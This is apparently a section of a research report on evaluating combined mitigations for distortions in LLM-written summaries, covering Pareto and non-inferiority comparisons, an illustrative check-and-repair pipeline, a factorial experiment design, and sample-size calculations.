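A developer can avoid choosing weights by looking for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one measure better and none worse. The table uses invented scores, where lower is always better, to show how this differs from a weighted sum.

| Summariser | Framing changes | Position gap | Summaries with an unsupported claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
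| Baseline | 15% | 10 | 12% | 12.3 |
| A | 14% | 10 | 11% | 11.7 |
| B | 8% | 11 | 9% | 9.3 |
| C | 15% | 17 | 1% | 11.0 |

Only A improves on the baseline without making any measure worse. B is much better on two measures but one point worse on the third. C has a better average than A and nearly eliminates unsupported claims, but it makes the position gap much larger.

Requiring a strict Pareto improvement would be impractical with measured scores, because a method with no real effect on three independent measures would look worse on at least one of them about 88% of the time by chance. A non-inferiority margin allows for this by setting the largest acceptable worsening in advance. With a margin of two points, B would be acceptable and C would not, assuming the scores were exact.

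Developers can build similar limits into the model. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, train a model to maximise a primary goal while keeping the others above set thresholds. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies such thresholds while the model writes, without retraining it. Developers can also put the goals in a strict order of priority, as in *SPA* (2025), but the top goal then needs a sensible threshold. If faithfulness came first and had to be as high as possible, the four-token summary might rank first.

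A method that improves one measure and stays within the margin on the other two is a safe targeted mitigation. It has to improve at least two measures to qualify as a joint mitigation.

### Choosing a margin

Medical regulators have long experience with margins, because companies often need to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the example of reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials suggested that the established drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for uncertainty. The FDA wanted a new drug to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase.

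The decision to keep half was a judgement, although the uncertainty came from data. A margin for framing changes would need a similar judgement, based on less evidence. In the experiment with product reviews, extreme changes raised decisions to buy by 32 percentage points. If a method caused two more framing changes per 100 summaries and both were that extreme, they would lead to about 0.6 extra decisions to buy. That may be tolerable for headlamps, but it doesn't justify a two-point margin for medical notes. No comparable estimate exists for primacy bias or hallucination.

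Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, so that they can't choose one their method happens to meet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation steering in models that use software tools, added a seven-point margin after its main results were in, and it labels that analysis exploratory. Researchers should also compare each new version with the original baseline, not just its predecessor. Otherwise, five updates that each lose two points could add up to a ten-point loss that no single comparison shows.

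Poor measurement is a greater danger here than in an ordinary test for improvement. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), warns that a trial with little ability to detect differences is more likely to find non-inferiority where there is none. Suppose a judge detects 75% of real framing changes but also reports a change in 15% of summaries that have none. Then

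measured rate = 15% + 0.6 × true rate

A method that raises the true rate by three points appears to raise it by only 1.8, which is within a two-point margin. Researchers could check for this error by adding known distortions to some of the summaries. If the judge misses many of them, a finding of "no worse" is weak evidence.

### An example pipeline

The following pipeline is an illustration, not a tested method:

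1. The model summarises the beginning, middle and end of the source separately.
2. It merges the partial summaries into one.
3. A program compares each claim in the result with the source and deletes unsupported claims.
4. A classifier compares the sentiment of the summary and the source, and the model rewrites the summary if they differ.

Alessa and colleagues tested the first two steps together as the Partial Summaries Ensemble. For Llama-3-8B, framing changes rose from 14.5% to 16.5% on reviews and from 21.9% to 28.5% on interviews. The primacy score rose from 7.0% to 15.4% on reviews and from 4.0% to 14.1% on interviews, although the baseline runs may also have differed in other ways.

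Weighted Summaries is a better comparison for the merging step because it joins the partial summaries without rewriting them. On interviews, the merged version's primacy score was four to five points higher than that of Weighted Summaries for all three models. On reviews, the two methods were within a point of each other. Merging may undo some of the benefit of splitting an interview. But Weighted Summaries also limits the length of each part, which could explain the difference.

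The later steps can also undo each other. For the tablet review, the partial summaries might mention the apps and homepages, then the small storage, then the return, the speakers and the battery. Because the opening also mentions Kindles, the model might write during the merge that the tablet's battery drains faster than a Kindle's. The claim check finds no support for the comparison and deletes the sentence, which also removes a real complaint about the battery and makes the summary more positive. The sentiment check detects this change, and the model compensates by adding that the battery barely lasts an hour. The review doesn't say that, but the claim check has already run, so the error remains.

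If the program checked tone first and invented facts second, it would delete the invented battery life, but the deletion could change the tone, which would not be checked again. In either order, the final text is only verified for the property checked last. Neither check covers whether important points are still included, so a rewrite could also drop one that the first step had preserved.

A safer version would add a coverage check and repeat every check after each edit. Suppose each repair fixes its fault but has a 20% chance of causing another. After three rounds of repair, 0.8% of the summaries that needed a repair would still have a fault, and the program could flag these for a person to review. Real repairs might go wrong more often, especially on texts that mix praise and complaint.

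More limited edits would also help. The claim check could correct a sentence instead of deleting it, and it should compare claims with the original review, since the partial summaries may already contain mistakes. The sentiment step could restore an omitted complaint, such as "Also a battery hog", instead of strengthening the wording. Even without repairs, one pass takes at least six operations: three partial summaries, a merge and two checks.

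### The missing experiment

To find out whether mitigations work together, researchers could test every combination of three: one aimed at position (P), one aimed at tone (T) and one that checks claims (C). The eight arms would be no mitigation, P, T, C, P+T, P+C, T+C and P+T+C, and the model would summarise the same texts in each.

This design can reveal interactions. Suppose framing changes occur in 14.5% of summaries with no mitigation, 10.5% with T, 15.5% with C and 14.5% with T+C. Then

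interaction = (14.5 − 15.5) − (10.5 − 14.5) = 3 points

The tone mitigation removes four points on its own but only one when the claim check is running. Testing each method alone would not reveal this. Researchers can find the average side effect of C on framing by comparing the four arms that include it with the four that don't.

A separate automatic judge for each distortion should score every summary, and none of these judges should be part of a mitigation. If a model rewrites a summary until a classifier accepts it, a good score from the same classifier proves little. People should also score every summary, without knowing which arm produced it. Where a test uses true-or-false questions, researchers should report more than accuracy. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compared models at two randomness settings. One Qwen model passed its equivalence test on accuracy but not on a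 measure more sensitive to the balance between false positives and false negatives. A response bias would show up in that balance.

The experimental arms should differ only in which mitigations they use. When a mitigation is off, the model should still do a neutral rewrite with a prompt of similar length, because extra text and extra passes can themselves change a summary. Researchers should also keep summary length roughly constant and measure how many important points each summary keeps. The texts should include favourable and unfavourable reviews, interviews, news stories that begin with the main point, and some false or slanted sources. Otherwise, a method that pushes every summary in the same direction could score well only because it suits the sample.

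### How many texts it needs

For a method that truly has no effect on a measure, the number of texts per arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the base rate and d is the margin. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a harmless method passes. With Llama-3-8B's framing rate of 14.5% on reviews and a two-point margin, n is about 3,800. Detecting a real two-point improvement takes a similar number.

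If three independent tests must all pass with an overall power of 80%, each needs a power of 92.8%, because 0.928³ is about 0.8. That raises z₂ to 1.463 and n to about 6,000, assuming the same base rate for all three. The base rate for unsupported claims in these summaries is unknown, so a small pilot would be needed first to estimate it. The FDA and EMA normally use a stricter error rate of 2.5%, which would raise n to about 4,900 for a single test and 7,300 when all three must pass.

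Alessa and colleagues used 1,000 texts of each kind. At that size, a harmless method would pass a test with a two-point margin only about 35% of the time. Similarly, in *M-GATE*, many groups of about 100 items failed a five-point equivalence test only because they were too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating power before running an evaluation to find out whether its results could settle the question.

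The formula assumes that each arm has different texts. If all arms share the same texts, researchers can use a paired test, which for a harmless method needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (share of texts whose result changes) / d²

If 10% of results change, one test needs about 1,550 texts and three tests need about 2,400. Related texts increase the number further, because several reviews of one product are not fully independent. With five reviews per product and a correlation of 0.1 between them, researchers would need about 40% more texts. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops non-inferiority tests for comparing two models on such clustered data.

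It is much harder to show that a method is acceptable when it does slight harm. If its true effect is to raise framing changes by one point, only one point of the two-point margin remains, and the required sample size roughly quadruples.

Researchers should also name one combination in advance as the main candidate, because picking the best of seven mitigated arms increases the risk of a false success. Requiring the candidate to pass all three tests doesn't add to that risk. Correcting for seven attempts would mean an error rate of about 0.7% for each arm and a larger sample.

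Human scoring would probably be the largest expense. Eight arms with 2,400 texts each produce 19,200 summaries, and at five minutes per summary, one round of scoring takes 1,600 hours. To save money, people could score a random sample from each arm, and the researchers could use those scores to estimate the automatic judges' errors. The results would be less precise, and the researchers would have to include that uncertainty when they compare each difference with its margin.
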